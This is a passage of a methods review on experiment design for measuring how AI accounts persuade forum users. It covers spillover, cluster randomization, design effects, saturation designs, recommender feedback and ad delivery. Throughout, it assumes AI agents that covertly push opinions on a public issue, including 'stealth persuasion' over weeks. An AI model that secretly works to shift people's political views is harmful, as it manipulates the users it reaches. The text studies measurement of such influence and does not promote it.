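Here $\gamma$ is how far a person's support moves when the average support among their contacts moves by one point. The global effect is $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so hubs no longer increase it. If people have many contacts, the test captures about $\beta$, or a share of about $1-\gamma$ of the global effect. If the direct effect $\beta$ were the forum team's three points and $\gamma$ were 0.5, a full release would raise support by six points.

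This holds only if people notice what their contacts think and move towards it, by the same amount per point whatever they thought before. The AI's influence must also last long enough to spread. In the British survey, most of the effect of talking with a chatbot had faded after a month, so persuasion might not pass through many people unless the agents kept posting.

The value of $\gamma$ for political opinions could be small. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* tested whether messages favouring government investment spread between friends. The official information changed participants' opinions on average. However, over ten rounds, their opinions did not clearly depend on how many of their three selected friends were assigned to see messages favouring investment.

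### Are social media experiments biased towards zero?

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that trials that randomize individuals will usually underestimate the effects of social media. One reason is spillover, since a user whom researchers switch to a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the ranking algorithm. Another reason is that some effects take longer to build up than the trial lasts.

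Their third reason is *hysteresis*, which means that removing a cause may not undo its effect. For example, deleting a bot doesn't undo its past influence. Hysteresis weakens trials that take social media away from long-time users, but it matters less for a team that adds AI agents to a forum.

Influence that spreads between users affects how to read some prominent null results. In 2020, three experiments changed what Facebook users saw in their feeds, and each moved hostility between supporters of different parties by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Cunningham (2023) estimates that the aggregate effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these trials measured, partly because they lasted only weeks and left the feeds of participants' friends unchanged. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in hostility, which began decades before social media existed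 and was largest among Americans least likely to be online. The trials therefore don't rule out a large effect, but they aren't evidence of one either. The same applies to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), which removed political ads from randomly chosen users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarization.

Spillover biases results towards zero if it simply mixes the two groups. *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (Wilson and Uminsky, 2017) models it as people switching groups without the researchers' knowledge. Suppose the AI replies raise support by 3 points, support has a standard deviation of 20, and a fifth of the forum's users effectively get the other group's treatment. The expected difference falls to 1.8 points, and the chance of detecting it in a one-sided test at the 5% level falls from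 77% to 41%. The rate of false positives doesn't change, because a treatment that does nothing has no effect to spread. In this model, spillover is therefore a reason to read less into a null result, but not a reason to doubt a positive one.

Other kinds of spillover can bias results in the opposite direction. Eckles and colleagues also use a more general linear model, in which treating user $j$ changes user $i$'s outcome by $B_{ij}$. The difference in means captures only the effects of people's own treatment, $B_{ii}$, so its bias is

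$$\text{difference in means} - \text{global effect} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij}$$

The test underestimates a positive effect only if the total influence from other people's treatment is positive too. Suppose an AI reply raises its recipient's support by 3 points. Depending on how people react to the replies that others receive, the same test result is compatible with very different global effects:

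| Effect of AI replies to everyone else | Global effect | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| +2: people find the arguments convincing | +5 | +3 |
| −1: people get tired of AI replies | +2 | +3 |
| −4: people turn against the campaign | −1 | +3 |

The reverse could easily happen on a public forum. If a reply hardens its recipient's opposition and lowers their support by 1 point, but AI replies to others raise everyone's support by 3 points, the global effect is +2 points while the test shows −1 point.

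The estimate can also have the wrong sign if the treatment attracts new users. Suppose 500 treated users go from 10 posts a day to 11 and bring in 250 newcomers who write 5 a day each. The forum gains 1,750 posts a day, but the treated group's average, including the newcomers, falls to 9, below the control group's 10. In Trencséni's simulations of this situation, the ordinary difference in averages was negative in almost every case.

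Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that overestimates are possible and that negative feedback can reverse an effect. But *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which they cite for systematic underestimation, describes two Facebook experiments with biases in opposite directions. Each experiment included one test that assigned users individually and another that assigned whole groups of connected or neighbouring users. Group assignment keeps more of the spillover within each group.

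The first experiment changed how people reply to Stories, which are short posts that disappear after a day. Viewers sent about 24% fewer emoji replies in both the individual-level and group-level tests. The individual-level test found no clear change in the emoji replies creators received, because each creator had viewers in both the treatment and control groups. The group-level test found a 6.4% drop.

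The second experiment showed job adverts with few applicants more prominently and counted applications to jobs that nobody had applied for yet. Once a treated user applied for such a job, a control user's application to it no longer counted. This lowered the control group's total, so the individual-level test overestimated the increase as 71.8%, compared with 49.7% in the group-level test. Posts that compete for attention can create a similar bias.

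Spillover will usually cause a study to underestimate an effect that spreads by imitation, such as an effect on sharing or voting. AI persuasion on a forum could involve imitation, irritation and competition at once, so a team shouldn't assume its estimate is a lower bound.

### Measured spillover on real platforms

The best-known measurement comes from a Facebook experiment with 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections, published in 2012. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarizes it and reports a repeat from the 2012 presidential election. In both years, Facebook showed people a reminder to vote, along with friends who said they had voted. The researchers matched users to public voting records and compared the close friends of people who did and did not receive the message.

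*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two simultaneous experiments on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Both tested the same changes meant to encourage sharing, but one assigned individuals and the other assigned groups of connected users.

| Experiment | Outcome | Direct effect or individual-level test | Including more of the spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
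| Facebook 2010, Jones and colleagues | Extra votes | 60,000 | 340,000 |
| Facebook 2012, Jones and colleagues | Extra votes | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| Facebook Stories, Karrer and colleagues | Emoji replies that creators received | +0.7% (not significant) | −6.4% |
| Facebook Jobs, Karrer and colleagues | Applications to jobs without applicants | +71.8% | +49.7% |
| Kuaishou, Min and colleagues | Shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |

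The 95% interval for the message's direct effect on voting in 2012 is roughly 11,000 to 160,000 votes, so the ratio of indirect to direct votes is very uncertain. Each close friend assigned to see the message in a banner at the top of the page raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points, but friends assigned to see it among other posts had no detectable influence. An offline experiment described in *Social networks and voter turnout* found stronger transmission within households, where 60% of the effect of a canvasser's visit passed to the other voter in the home.

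None of these experiments measured beliefs. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent field evidence on political expression, from a 20-week campaign on X in Nigeria. The experiment covered 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate, about half of whom were assigned to receive videos in which celebrities argued against it. Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treated group. Participants with many treated contacts behaved no differently from those with few, but there was little opportunity for spillover. Only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment, and participants reposted mostly different accounts from one month to the next.

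Jahani and colleagues did find spillover among 400 accounts outside the experiment that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the videos, reposts of its hateful content fell by 2.9% among participants and 2.1% among other users. The second figure is less certain (p = 0.075), and the team's estimate of a 53% average reduction extrapolates from these small differences. The team thinks X's ranking algorithm probably showed these accounts' posts to fewer people once treated users stopped reposting them. Users who never received a video would then have seen less hateful content, even though no participant had persuaded them.

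## Does assigning whole communities instead of individuals solve the problem?

*Cluster randomization* assigns whole groups of connected users to treatment or control together. Treated users have mostly treated contacts and control users have mostly untreated ones, so the comparison picks up influence that an individual-level test misses. This works only to the extent that influence stays inside the groups. On large platforms, more than half of people's ties often lead outside their group, and background bots that post everywhere add further connections between groups.

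The congestion-charge forum is too small for such a test, so suppose the team moves its study to a platform where 200,000 people discuss traffic in 400 local communities of 500 users each.

### From a contact graph to a comparison

In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander et al. (2013) proposed a four-step method for networks that aren't already divided into separate groups.

1. The team draws a contact graph, in which each user is a point and a line joins any two users who probably influence each other. Kuaishou's graph, for example, combined the five kinds of social relationship most closely correlated with sharing.
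2. An algorithm divides the graph into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. Eckles and colleagues used a simple one, which picks a user, sets aside everyone within two steps of that user, and repeats this until nobody is left. Everyone then joins the nearest of the picked users.
3. The team tosses a coin for each cluster, and the agents reply either to everyone in it or to nobody.
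4. The team subtracts the average outcome in control clusters from the average in treated clusters. It calculates the margin of error from the differences between clusters, not between individual users.

In the linear spillover model, the comparison now includes the effects users have on others in their own cluster and misses only those that cross between clusters. Eckles and colleagues prove that assigning whole clusters can't increase the bias, whichever clusters the team uses, as long as nobody's treatment lowers anyone's outcome.

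Assigning whole communities can make the estimate worse when AI replies raise support within a community but lower it in others. Suppose an AI reply raises its recipient's support by 3 points and replies to the rest of the community raise it by 2 more, but replies in all the other communities lower it by 2 because people get tired of the campaign. The global effect is 3 points. An individual-level test gives 3, which is correct only because the other two effects happen to cancel, and a cluster-level test gives 5.

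### How many ties must stay inside clusters?

Trencséni extends the formula for the captured share of the global effect to cluster designs. With $\phi$ as the share of ties that join two users in the same cluster,

$$\frac{\text{difference in means}}{\text{global effect}} \approx \frac{1-\nu\rho}{1-\nu\rho\phi}$$

| Ties inside clusters, $\phi$ | Weak amplification, $\nu\rho = 0.2$ | Medium, $\nu\rho = 0.5$ | Strong, $\nu\rho = 0.9$ |
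|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (individual-level test) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 85% | 59% | 14% |
| 50% | 89% | 67% | 18% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 36% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 69% |

To capture 90% of the global effect, a team needs about 56% of ties inside clusters when amplification is weak, 89% when it is medium and 99% when it is strong. The formula assumes a network without hubs. In Trencséni's simulated networks with hubs, clustering reduced the bias only a little because the algorithm couldn't keep many ties inside clusters. Very large clusters increased the total error.

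Clustering can look very effective in simulations. Min and colleagues removed 87% to 89% of the bias on artificial networks, but 95% of shares stayed within the same experimental group. Eckles and colleagues reduced the typical error, which combines bias and chance, by about 40% on a network of 1,000 users whose contacts mostly knew one another.

Real networks are harder to divide. *Causal Inference in Social Platforms Under Approximate Interference Networks* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) simulated a treatment on a real network of 100,015 WeChat users. The algorithm found 828 clusters, but only 28.7% of ties fell inside them, and clustering removed just 16% to 19% of the bias. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) cites earlier work in which 65% to 79% of ties crossed between clusters.

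A live test that assigns whole clusters can still miss most of an effect. In the Facebook Stories experiment, about 40% of ties fell inside the clusters. The design being tested made viewers send 24% fewer emoji replies. Every reply sent is also received, so giving everyone the design would cut the replies creators receive by roughly as much. The cluster-level test measured a drop of 6.4%, only about a quarter of the full effect on creators.

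The Kuaishou experiment is harder to interpret. Min and colleagues report that 90% of the treated group's shares stayed in that group, compared with 50% in the individual-level test. But these percentages include only shares between people in the experiment, which covered 2% of Kuaishou's users. Of all shares on the platform, 44.7% stayed inside clusters. In the linear model, clustering at that level can raise an estimate by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.447), or 1.8, but the estimated effect on sharing rose by a factor of 3.4. Sharing may spread among close contacts more strongly than in the linear model, or the treated clusters may have differed from the control clusters by chance.

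### The cost in precision

People in the same community tend to have similar opinions, so 500 users from one community provide less information than 500 users from all over the platform. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between communities. If support for the congestion charge has a standard deviation of 20 and the intraclass correlation is 0.01, community averages differ with a standard deviation of only 2. Yet even this small correlation matters, because the *design effect*, the factor by which it inflates the variance of the estimate, grows with the number of users per community, $m$:

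$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1) \times \text{intraclass correlation} = 1 + 499 \times 0.01 = 5.99$$

The 200,000 users therefore provide as much information as about 33,400 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 times as wide as it would be if all of them were independent. If a team treated the users as independent in its analysis, it would find a "significant" effect in about 42% of experiments with a treatment that does nothing, instead of 5%.

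Adding more users per community would barely help. With 400 communities and this correlation, the study can never provide more information than 40,000 independent users would. The team can save a lot of money by surveying fewer people. If it surveys 50 users in each community, the design effect is only 1.49, and the 20,000 interviews provide as much information as about 13,400 independent ones. That is 40% of the larger survey's information from a tenth of the interviews, but the margin of error would be 0.034 standard deviations, as large as the entire effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion in the UBI experiment.

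The Facebook Jobs experiment also lost precision when it assigned whole communities. Its estimate had a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points when it assigned individuals and 17.8 when it assigned commuting zones. Karrer and colleagues expect that many product changes don't need a cluster-level test, because when spillover is weak, the noise from assigning clusters adds more error than the bias from assigning individuals.

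Larger clusters keep more ties between users inside them but leave fewer units to compare. Researchers disagree about whether clusters should be similar in size. On a Facebook graph of about two billion users, Karrer and colleagues found that unequal clusters kept many more ties inside than equal ones and allowed effects of similar size to be detected. Min and colleagues limit cluster size instead. In one city's network of 550,000 users, a standard algorithm kept 54.8% of ties inside clusters but put a fifth of all users in a single cluster. Their version kept 51.1% inside, and its largest cluster had about 37,000 users. Unequal clusters worked for Facebook because it had a very large number of them. With a few hundred clusters, one that held a fifth of the users could determine the result by itself, so a size limit seems worth the lost ties.

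LinkedIn has used small "ego-clusters", each consisting of one member and that member's direct contacts. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a new way of forming them made the sample five times as large without making the clusters worse.

Data from before the study can recover much of the lost precision. In one Kuaishou analysis of how many users were still active a week later, adjusting for users' earlier behaviour removed 94% of the variance, which made the 95% interval a quarter as wide. A persuasion study could adjust for what the same users thought about the congestion charge before the agents arrived.

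### Treating a different share of each community

With every community either fully treated or untreated, the team can't separate what the AI replies do to their recipients from what they do to bystanders. A *two-stage saturation design* can. The team first assigns each community a treated share, and then picks individuals at random within the community at that share. (In this design, "saturation" means the share of users assigned to treatment, not the share of accounts that are automated.)

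Suppose the team assigns 100 communities to each of four shares and measures these average levels of support:

| Share of users who get AI replies | Untreated users | Treated users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | (none) | 55.0 |
| 25% | 56.0 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 56.6 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 56.8 | 58.8 | 58.3 |

Three comparisons give three different effects, here for the communities at 50%:

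- The direct effect is the difference between treated and untreated users in the same communities, 59.6 − 56.6 = 3.0 points.
- The spillover on untreated users is the difference between them and users in communities without agents, 56.6 − 55.0 = 1.6 points.
- The overall effect is the difference between all users in these communities and users in communities without agents, 58.1 − 55.0 = 3.1 points.

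With half of users treated, the overall effect equals the spillover plus the treated share times the direct effect, or 1.6 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 3.1 points. An individual-level test with the same share treated would find only the direct effect of 3.0 points. It also wouldn't show that the direct effect falls from 3.6 points at 25% treated to 2.0 at 75%, perhaps because people tire of AI replies. The 25% row is the most relevant for a developer whose release will reach a fifth of users. The table doesn't include the global effect, so to estimate it the team would need some fully treated communities or an assumption about how the effects change at higher treated shares.

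The design effect applies to comparisons between communities but not to those within them. Even if all 200,000 users answered the survey, the overall effect would be 0.2 points larger at the 75% level than at the 50% level, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, so the team couldn't tell whether the agents' influence was levelling off. The direct effect at the 50% level is a comparison within communities, so its margin would be smaller, about 0.35 points.

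When Hudgens and Halloran analyzed designs of this kind, they assumed that communities don't affect one another and that only the share of a community that is treated matters, not which members are treated, as Sävje (2021) explains in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*. If it does matter which members are treated, the three effects are still meaningful as averages over all the ways of choosing them. But if communities affect one another, the 0% communities no longer show what the platform would be like without agents. If the agents' arguments had already raised support in those communities by half a point, the estimated spillover and overall effects would both be half a point too small.

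Eckles and colleagues suggest a variant called "hole punching", which reverses the assignment of a few users in each cluster. For example, the agents might reply to 95% of users in treated communities and 5% in control communities. Results from the few treated users in control communities then closely approximate the direct effect of treating one person alone, and comparing treated with control communities captures most of the global effect.

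### Weighting users by their chance of exposure

Many people take part in several communities, so no way of dividing the platform gives them a purely treated or purely untreated environment. An exposure mapping can account for this in the analysis, for instance by comparing users whose contacts all got AI replies with users whose contacts got none.

That comparison gives too much weight to people with few contacts. If the team tosses a separate coin for each user to decide who gets AI replies, the chance that all of a user's contacts are treated is one in two for someone with one contact and one in eight for someone with three. Suppose there are 400 users with one contact and 400 with three, and treating all their contacts raises support by 2 points in the first group and 6 in the second. The true average effect is 4 points. But only about 200 users in the first group and 50 in the second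 have all their contacts treated, and similar numbers have none treated, so the comparison gives 2.8 points.

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, correct this by weighting. The team knows how it assigned the treatment, so it can calculate the probability $\pi_i(d)$ that user $i$ ends up with exposure $d$. Each user who does then counts $1/\pi_i(d)$ times:

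$$\hat\mu(d) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,D_i=d} Y_i/\pi_i(d)}{\sum_{i:\,D_i=d} 1/\pi_i(d)}$$

Here $D_i$ is user $i$'s actual exposure. In the example, users with one contact count twice and users with three contacts count eight times, which gives the correct 4 points.

The correction can make estimates very noisy, because a few people with rare exposures must represent everyone like them. If each person is assigned by a separate coin toss, someone with 20 contacts has about a one in a million chance of having them all treated. Assigning whole clusters raises that chance to one in eight if the 20 contacts belong to three clusters. Ugander and colleagues show that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. They also show that suitable clusters can limit this to linear growth on networks where the number of people within reach doesn't rise too fast with each step from contacts to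 contacts of contacts and beyond.

In simulations, Eckles and colleagues limited the analysis to users who had the same assignment as at least three-quarters of their contacts. When they assigned users individually and spillover was weak, this restriction made the typical error almost five times as large. Improving the assignment generally helped more than improving the analysis.

An exposure mapping may also be wrong. Eckles and colleagues point out that the usual mappings conflict with the reason for using them, which is that people may respond to what their contacts do. If they do, then after two rounds they are also responding to their contacts' contacts, whom most mappings leave out.

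Sävje shows that the team can still estimate the average difference in outcomes between people with one exposure and people with another, averaged over everything the mapping leaves out. Each user's outcome will differ somewhat from what the mapping predicts, but even large errors average out in a big enough study if they are mostly unrelated across users. On the traffic platform, that could be true if everyone also reads a few strangers' posts and the strangers differ from user to user. It would not be true if a recommendation algorithm or a popular bot showed everyone the same post, because all the errors would then go in the same direction. A larger sample doesn't fix that, and the team usually can't tell from the data how closely the errors are related.

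The remaining estimate also depends on the design. When half of the platform is treated, users whose contacts got no AI replies still read posts by treated strangers, so the comparison doesn't give the global effect.

### Bots and algorithms connect separate communities

Assigning whole communities doesn't fully solve the problem if a background bot posts in all of them, even when no human ties cross between communities. In the earlier posting example, a bot that reposted 1% of everything doubled the global effect from two extra posts per user to four. A community-level test would capture all the influence that people have on one another, but it would miss the bot's contribution because the bot's reposts reach treated and control communities equally. The test would find an effect of two posts, half the true figure. Bots that leave control communities to follow the agents cause a different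 bias, which assigning whole communities doesn't remove either.

Background bots also distort the contact graph. If a bot replies to people in all 400 communities, a clustering algorithm may merge communities around it or split them. The team can prune suspected bots from the graph before forming the clusters, which is much safer than dropping them from the results. Because pruning happens before assignment, removing a real person by mistake makes the clusters slightly worse but doesn't bias the comparison, as long as the team puts that person back into a cluster as a subject.

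Pruning removes the bots from the graph but not from the platform. Suppose people have 1,000 ties, 850 of them inside communities, and bots add 500 ties that cross between communities. Pruning raises the measured share of ties inside communities from 57% to 85%. The higher figure is right if the bots post on a fixed schedule, because they don't pass on the agents' influence. If they repost what people write, 85% is too high. The team should keep a record of the pruned accounts and check which ones carry content between communities.

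Recommendation algorithms create ties that may not appear in the recorded network. WeChat has hundreds of billions of connections, so its experimenters usually keep only those with certain kinds of interaction in the past 28 days. Jiang and colleagues call the recorded network a "surrogate" for the real one and show that, in a linear model, the bias of an estimator that relies on it is proportional to the share of influence that travels along missing ties.

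Missing ties make clusters look more self-contained than they are. Suppose 90% of recorded ties are inside clusters, but a third of all influence comes from recommended posts by strangers in other communities. Then only 60% of influence comes from inside the cluster. With medium amplification, the test captures 71% of the global effect, while the team would calculate 91% from its graph. Trencséni recommends using a graph of who saw whose posts, which requires the platform's logs.

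The agents can also create new ties during the study, for example by starting arguments that attract strangers. Trencséni simulated a treatment that led people to befriend random users. The share of the global effect that the test captured fell as quickly with cluster-level assignment as with individual-level assignment, because about half of the new friends were in the other group.

### Communities that differ before the study

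Fatemi and Zheleva warn that cluster randomization can compare different kinds of people, such as mostly Democrats from Oklahoma in one group and mostly Republicans from New York in the other. In their test on a network of research papers linked by citations, increasing the number of clusters from two to 1,000 reduced the difference between treated and control papers from 0.40 to 0.18 on a measure of their characteristics, but raised the error from spillover from 0.015 to 0.059.

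A team runs its experiment only once, and with few clusters, a large chance difference between the groups is likely. Some researchers call this selection bias, although random assignment of clusters balances the groups on average over many repetitions.

One important difference between communities is baseline saturation, the share of accounts or posts that were already automated before the study. Suppose half of the 400 communities have no background bots, and each user in the other half meets five that support the congestion charge. On the earlier curve $R(d) = 12d/(d+5)$, average support then differs by 6 points between the two halves. With 400 communities, the treated and control groups will differ by chance by no more than 0.6 points in 95% of experiments. With only four communities, two of each kind, a third of the possible assignments put both high-bot communities in the same group,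 which produces an error of 6 points.

*Blocking* removes most of this error. The team sorts communities by baseline saturation, pairs neighbours on the list, and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the agents. Fatemi and Zheleva's method similarly matches clusters whose members are alike on many characteristics and assigns them to opposite groups. Kao (2017), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, found that balanced groups also limit the error when researchers analyze the results with a wrong model. Bot detectors' mistakes in measuring the baseline make the pairs less similar, but they don't bias the comparison, because the coin toss is still random.

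Even with perfect blocking, the populations still differ in one way. Facebook's system leaves out users who don't yet belong to a cluster, and new accounts often don't. On the traffic platform, this would exclude some recently created bots, but also newcomers who may be easier to persuade than long-standing members.

Blocking also lets the team report the added effect separately for communities with low and high baseline saturation. A smaller effect in high-saturation communities wouldn't prove that the bots make the agents less persuasive, because bot operators may target communities where people already have firm opinions about traffic.

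## How does competition for attention mislead, and what do marketplace experiments offer?

Posts compete for readers even when their writers have never met, and this creates a separate bias. Suppose each post on the congestion-charge forum gets 100 views, and the AI accounts reply to a random half of the posts. The replies make threads look livelier, so treated posts rise to 110 views. Readers spend no more time on the forum, so the ten extra views come from control posts, which fall to 90. The measured gain is 20 views per post. But if the AI accounts replied to every post, none would stand out and each would get 100 views, so the global effect is zero.

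The true effect is larger if livelier threads also draw readers away from other activities. Suppose AI replies make a post 1.22 times as attractive (110/90), and readers divide their attention among posts and other activities in proportion to how attractive each is.

| How often readers choose something other than a post | Views per treated post | Views per control post | Gain the test reports | Gain if every post is treated |
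|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 110 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Half of the time | 116 | 95 | 21 | 10 |
| Almost always | 122 | 100 | 22 | 22 |

The test result is nearly the same in all three cases, so a team can't use it to tell how much of the gain would remain after a full release.

An experiment on the forum could overstate the agents' effect on views, because competition for views usually inflates estimates. The same experiment could understate their effect on opinions, because influence that spreads by imitation usually shrinks estimates.

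Extra views may also persuade fewer people than the count suggests. If the agents' posts draw readers away from people or background bots making the same case for the charge, those readers see no more arguments for it than before.

### How large is the bias in real marketplaces?

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured interference bias directly on Airbnb. In a March 2019 experiment with 2.6 million listings, the company raised guest fees on some listings and lowered them on others. The team first formed clusters of listings that guests tended to view in the same search session. It assigned the fee change to each listing separately in a random quarter of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the rest.

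The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned separately, and by 0.277 when they were assigned in clusters. At least 20% of the first estimate (give or take 9 percentage points) was therefore an artefact, probably because guests switched from listings with the higher fee to listings with the lower one. The true share could be larger because listings in different clusters still competed. Hosts copying one another is an unlikely explanation, since only 21% of hosts had looked at another listing in their own area during the previous month.

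The bias was 29% in areas where listings were plentiful relative to demand and 12% where they were scarce, though the difference was not statistically significant. A forum resembles the areas with plentiful listings, because it has far more posts than anyone can read.

Other estimates vary widely. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* used a model to estimate that simple comparisons can be off by as much as 15% for clicks and 29% for bookings. All these figures come from people shopping or booking, so they are evidence that the bias can be large but a poor guide to its size on a forum.

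Eckles and colleagues proved that cluster assignment can't increase the bias, but their proof left out competition. Holtz and colleagues extend it to cases where every spillover is negative. The extended proof doesn't cover a mixture of positive and negative spillovers, which AI persuasion on a forum probably involves. For an outcome such as views, a team should form clusters from posts that appear in the same feeds, not from users who know one another.

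### Ranking algorithms that learn from both groups

Most platforms choose what to show with a recommender system, which uses users' past engagement to predict what each user will engage with next. If treated and control users share one recommender, it learns from both groups, so each group's behavior can affect what the other is shown. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

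Brennan and colleagues looked for effects of treatment on control countries in an experiment on a large recommender system, which increased the amount of recently published content shown to users in randomly chosen countries. Users in control countries also began to see more recent content if they usually engaged with the same content as users in treated countries. This suggests that the system had learned from treated users which new items were worth showing. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and they don't consider it rigorous proof.

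Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a larger effect of this kind in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In a week-long campaign in 2022, celebrities appeared in videos urging people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform slightly boosted these videos in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

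Luo and colleagues think the recommender detected that many users liked celebrity content and changed their feeds accordingly. The categories most closely related to celebrity entertainment gained the most space in treated users' feeds. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities made the app more appealing, but that appeal would not easily explain the pattern across categories.

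The same process could affect an AI persuasion study. An AI reply might draw a user into a thread about traffic, and the recommender might then show them more traffic threads written by people. Any resulting change of opinion would be part of the agents' added effect on this platform, but it should not be credited to the quality of the AI's arguments.

Shared learning usually makes the measured effect too small, because control users' feeds shift in the same direction as treated users' feeds. Luo and colleagues argue that this had little influence on their results, partly because they treated only 10% of users. A small treated group does limit the change in control users' feeds. But treated users' feeds then don't reflect what the recommender would have learned if everyone had been treated, so the estimate can still fall well short of the global effect.

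One remedy is to train a separate recommender for each group, using only that group's data. Each recommender then has less data to learn from and may make worse recommendations. This drop in quality cancels out of the comparison only if it affects both groups equally, which is unlikely when one group is much larger. Brennan and colleagues describe a way to address this by making the two groups the same size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

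### Can bots change what people see without contacting them?

Background bots also supply data to the recommender. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated 100 people with opinions between 0 and 1, initially centred on 0.5. A simple recommender showed each person one other opinion at a time, choosing whichever it predicted the person would engage with. Adding a single bot that always expressed an opinion of 0.8 moved the average opinion by more than ten percentage points. It also led the recommender to treat distance between two opinions as less of an obstacle to engagement.

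The simulation by Pescetelli and colleagues doesn't fully support their paper's title. They stress that only about 2% of the simulated people engaged with the bot directly, but that figure is for each step. Over the 90 steps in which the recommender was active, it adds up to roughly 180 engagements, or nearly two per person. People who had engaged with the bot could also influence others. The recommender ran both with and without the bot, so comparing the two conditions can't separate the recommender's contribution from ordinary persuasion.

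The mechanism is still plausible on a real platform. Bots that constantly like posts against the congestion charge could cause a recommender to show such posts more widely, including to people who never see a bot's own posts. A team that measures background influence by counting the bot posts its control users saw would miss this effect.

### Ads that reach different audiences

Some researchers deliver persuasive messages as paid ads because the platform then handles the random assignment. The platform's algorithm still selects who in each group sees the ad, and it may select different kinds of people for different ads. This is called *divergent delivery*.

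Suppose two equally effective ads ask people to sign a petition for the congestion charge. Whichever ad they see, 10% of cyclists and 2% of drivers sign. If the algorithm shows the first ad to an audience that is 80% cyclists and the second to one that is 20% cyclists, the signing rates are 8.4% and 3.6%, so the first ad looks more than twice as persuasive.

Burtch (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined two kinds of test that Meta offers advertisers. In 181,890 A/B tests, which compare versions of an ad, the versions reached clearly different audiences. In 3,204 Lift tests, which compare people eligible to see an ad with a control group that gets no ad, Burtch found no meaningful imbalance between the two groups. A Lift test can therefore show whether an ad worked on the people the algorithm picked. But running a Lift test for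 each ad would not show which message is better, because each result would still reflect a different audience.

Researchers can reduce the problem through the campaign's settings. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), which studied how comments under a post affect people's behaviour, gave every version the same budget and launched them all at once. It also tried to show each user only one ad and spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area, which left the algorithm little room to be selective. Burtch found that such choices help but none guarantees equal audiences.

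Experiments with AI accounts have the same problem. If a team compares a forceful agent with a mild one, the ranking algorithm may show the forceful agent's posts mostly to people who enjoy arguments.

### Should a team randomize posts, readers or both?

Marketplaces have buyers and sellers, and an experimenter can randomize either side. Johari and colleagues modelled a platform like Airbnb, where each booking makes a listing unavailable for a while. When customers are scarce and listings plentiful, listings compete for customers, so randomizing listings gives a biased estimate and randomizing customers gives an unbiased one. When listings are scarce, the reverse is true. They show that in both extremes, the biased design overestimates the effect of any change that makes listings more attractive to everyone.

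A forum post stays available however many people read it, so a forum is like the extreme case of a marketplace where customers are scarce. If competition for views is the only concern, a team should therefore randomize readers. The platform would show the AI replies to treated readers and hide them from control readers.

It could also randomize both sides, so that a reader sees AI replies only if both the reader and the thread are in the treatment group. In the opening example, each thread would then get these numbers of views per 1,000 readers:

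| Readers | Threads with AI replies | Threads without AI replies | Total for one thread of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (can see AI replies) | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Control (cannot see them) | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Comparing the two kinds of thread within the first row gives a misleading gain of 20 views. Comparing the totals gives the correct gain, which is zero, and the individual cells show which threads lost the views.

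A two-sided design can measure where attention goes, because each view, click or vote belongs to one reader and one thread. It adds much less to a study of beliefs, because a reader has the same opinion of the congestion charge in treated and control threads. To study beliefs, the team would still compare treated readers with control readers.

Hiding replies from some readers also can't undo how the agents change the discussion. A person who answers an AI account has less time to answer people, so control readers see fewer replies between people. They may also see a human reply to an argument hidden from them. Hiding posts from selected readers usually requires the platform's cooperation, too.

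More elaborate designs also give less precise estimates. In Johari and colleagues' simulations, the two-sided estimators that removed the most bias also had the largest increases in variance. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) adds that such designs can be hard to build and can introduce bias if a platform implements them badly. That is why many platforms still randomize only one side.

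### AI accounts as the treated units

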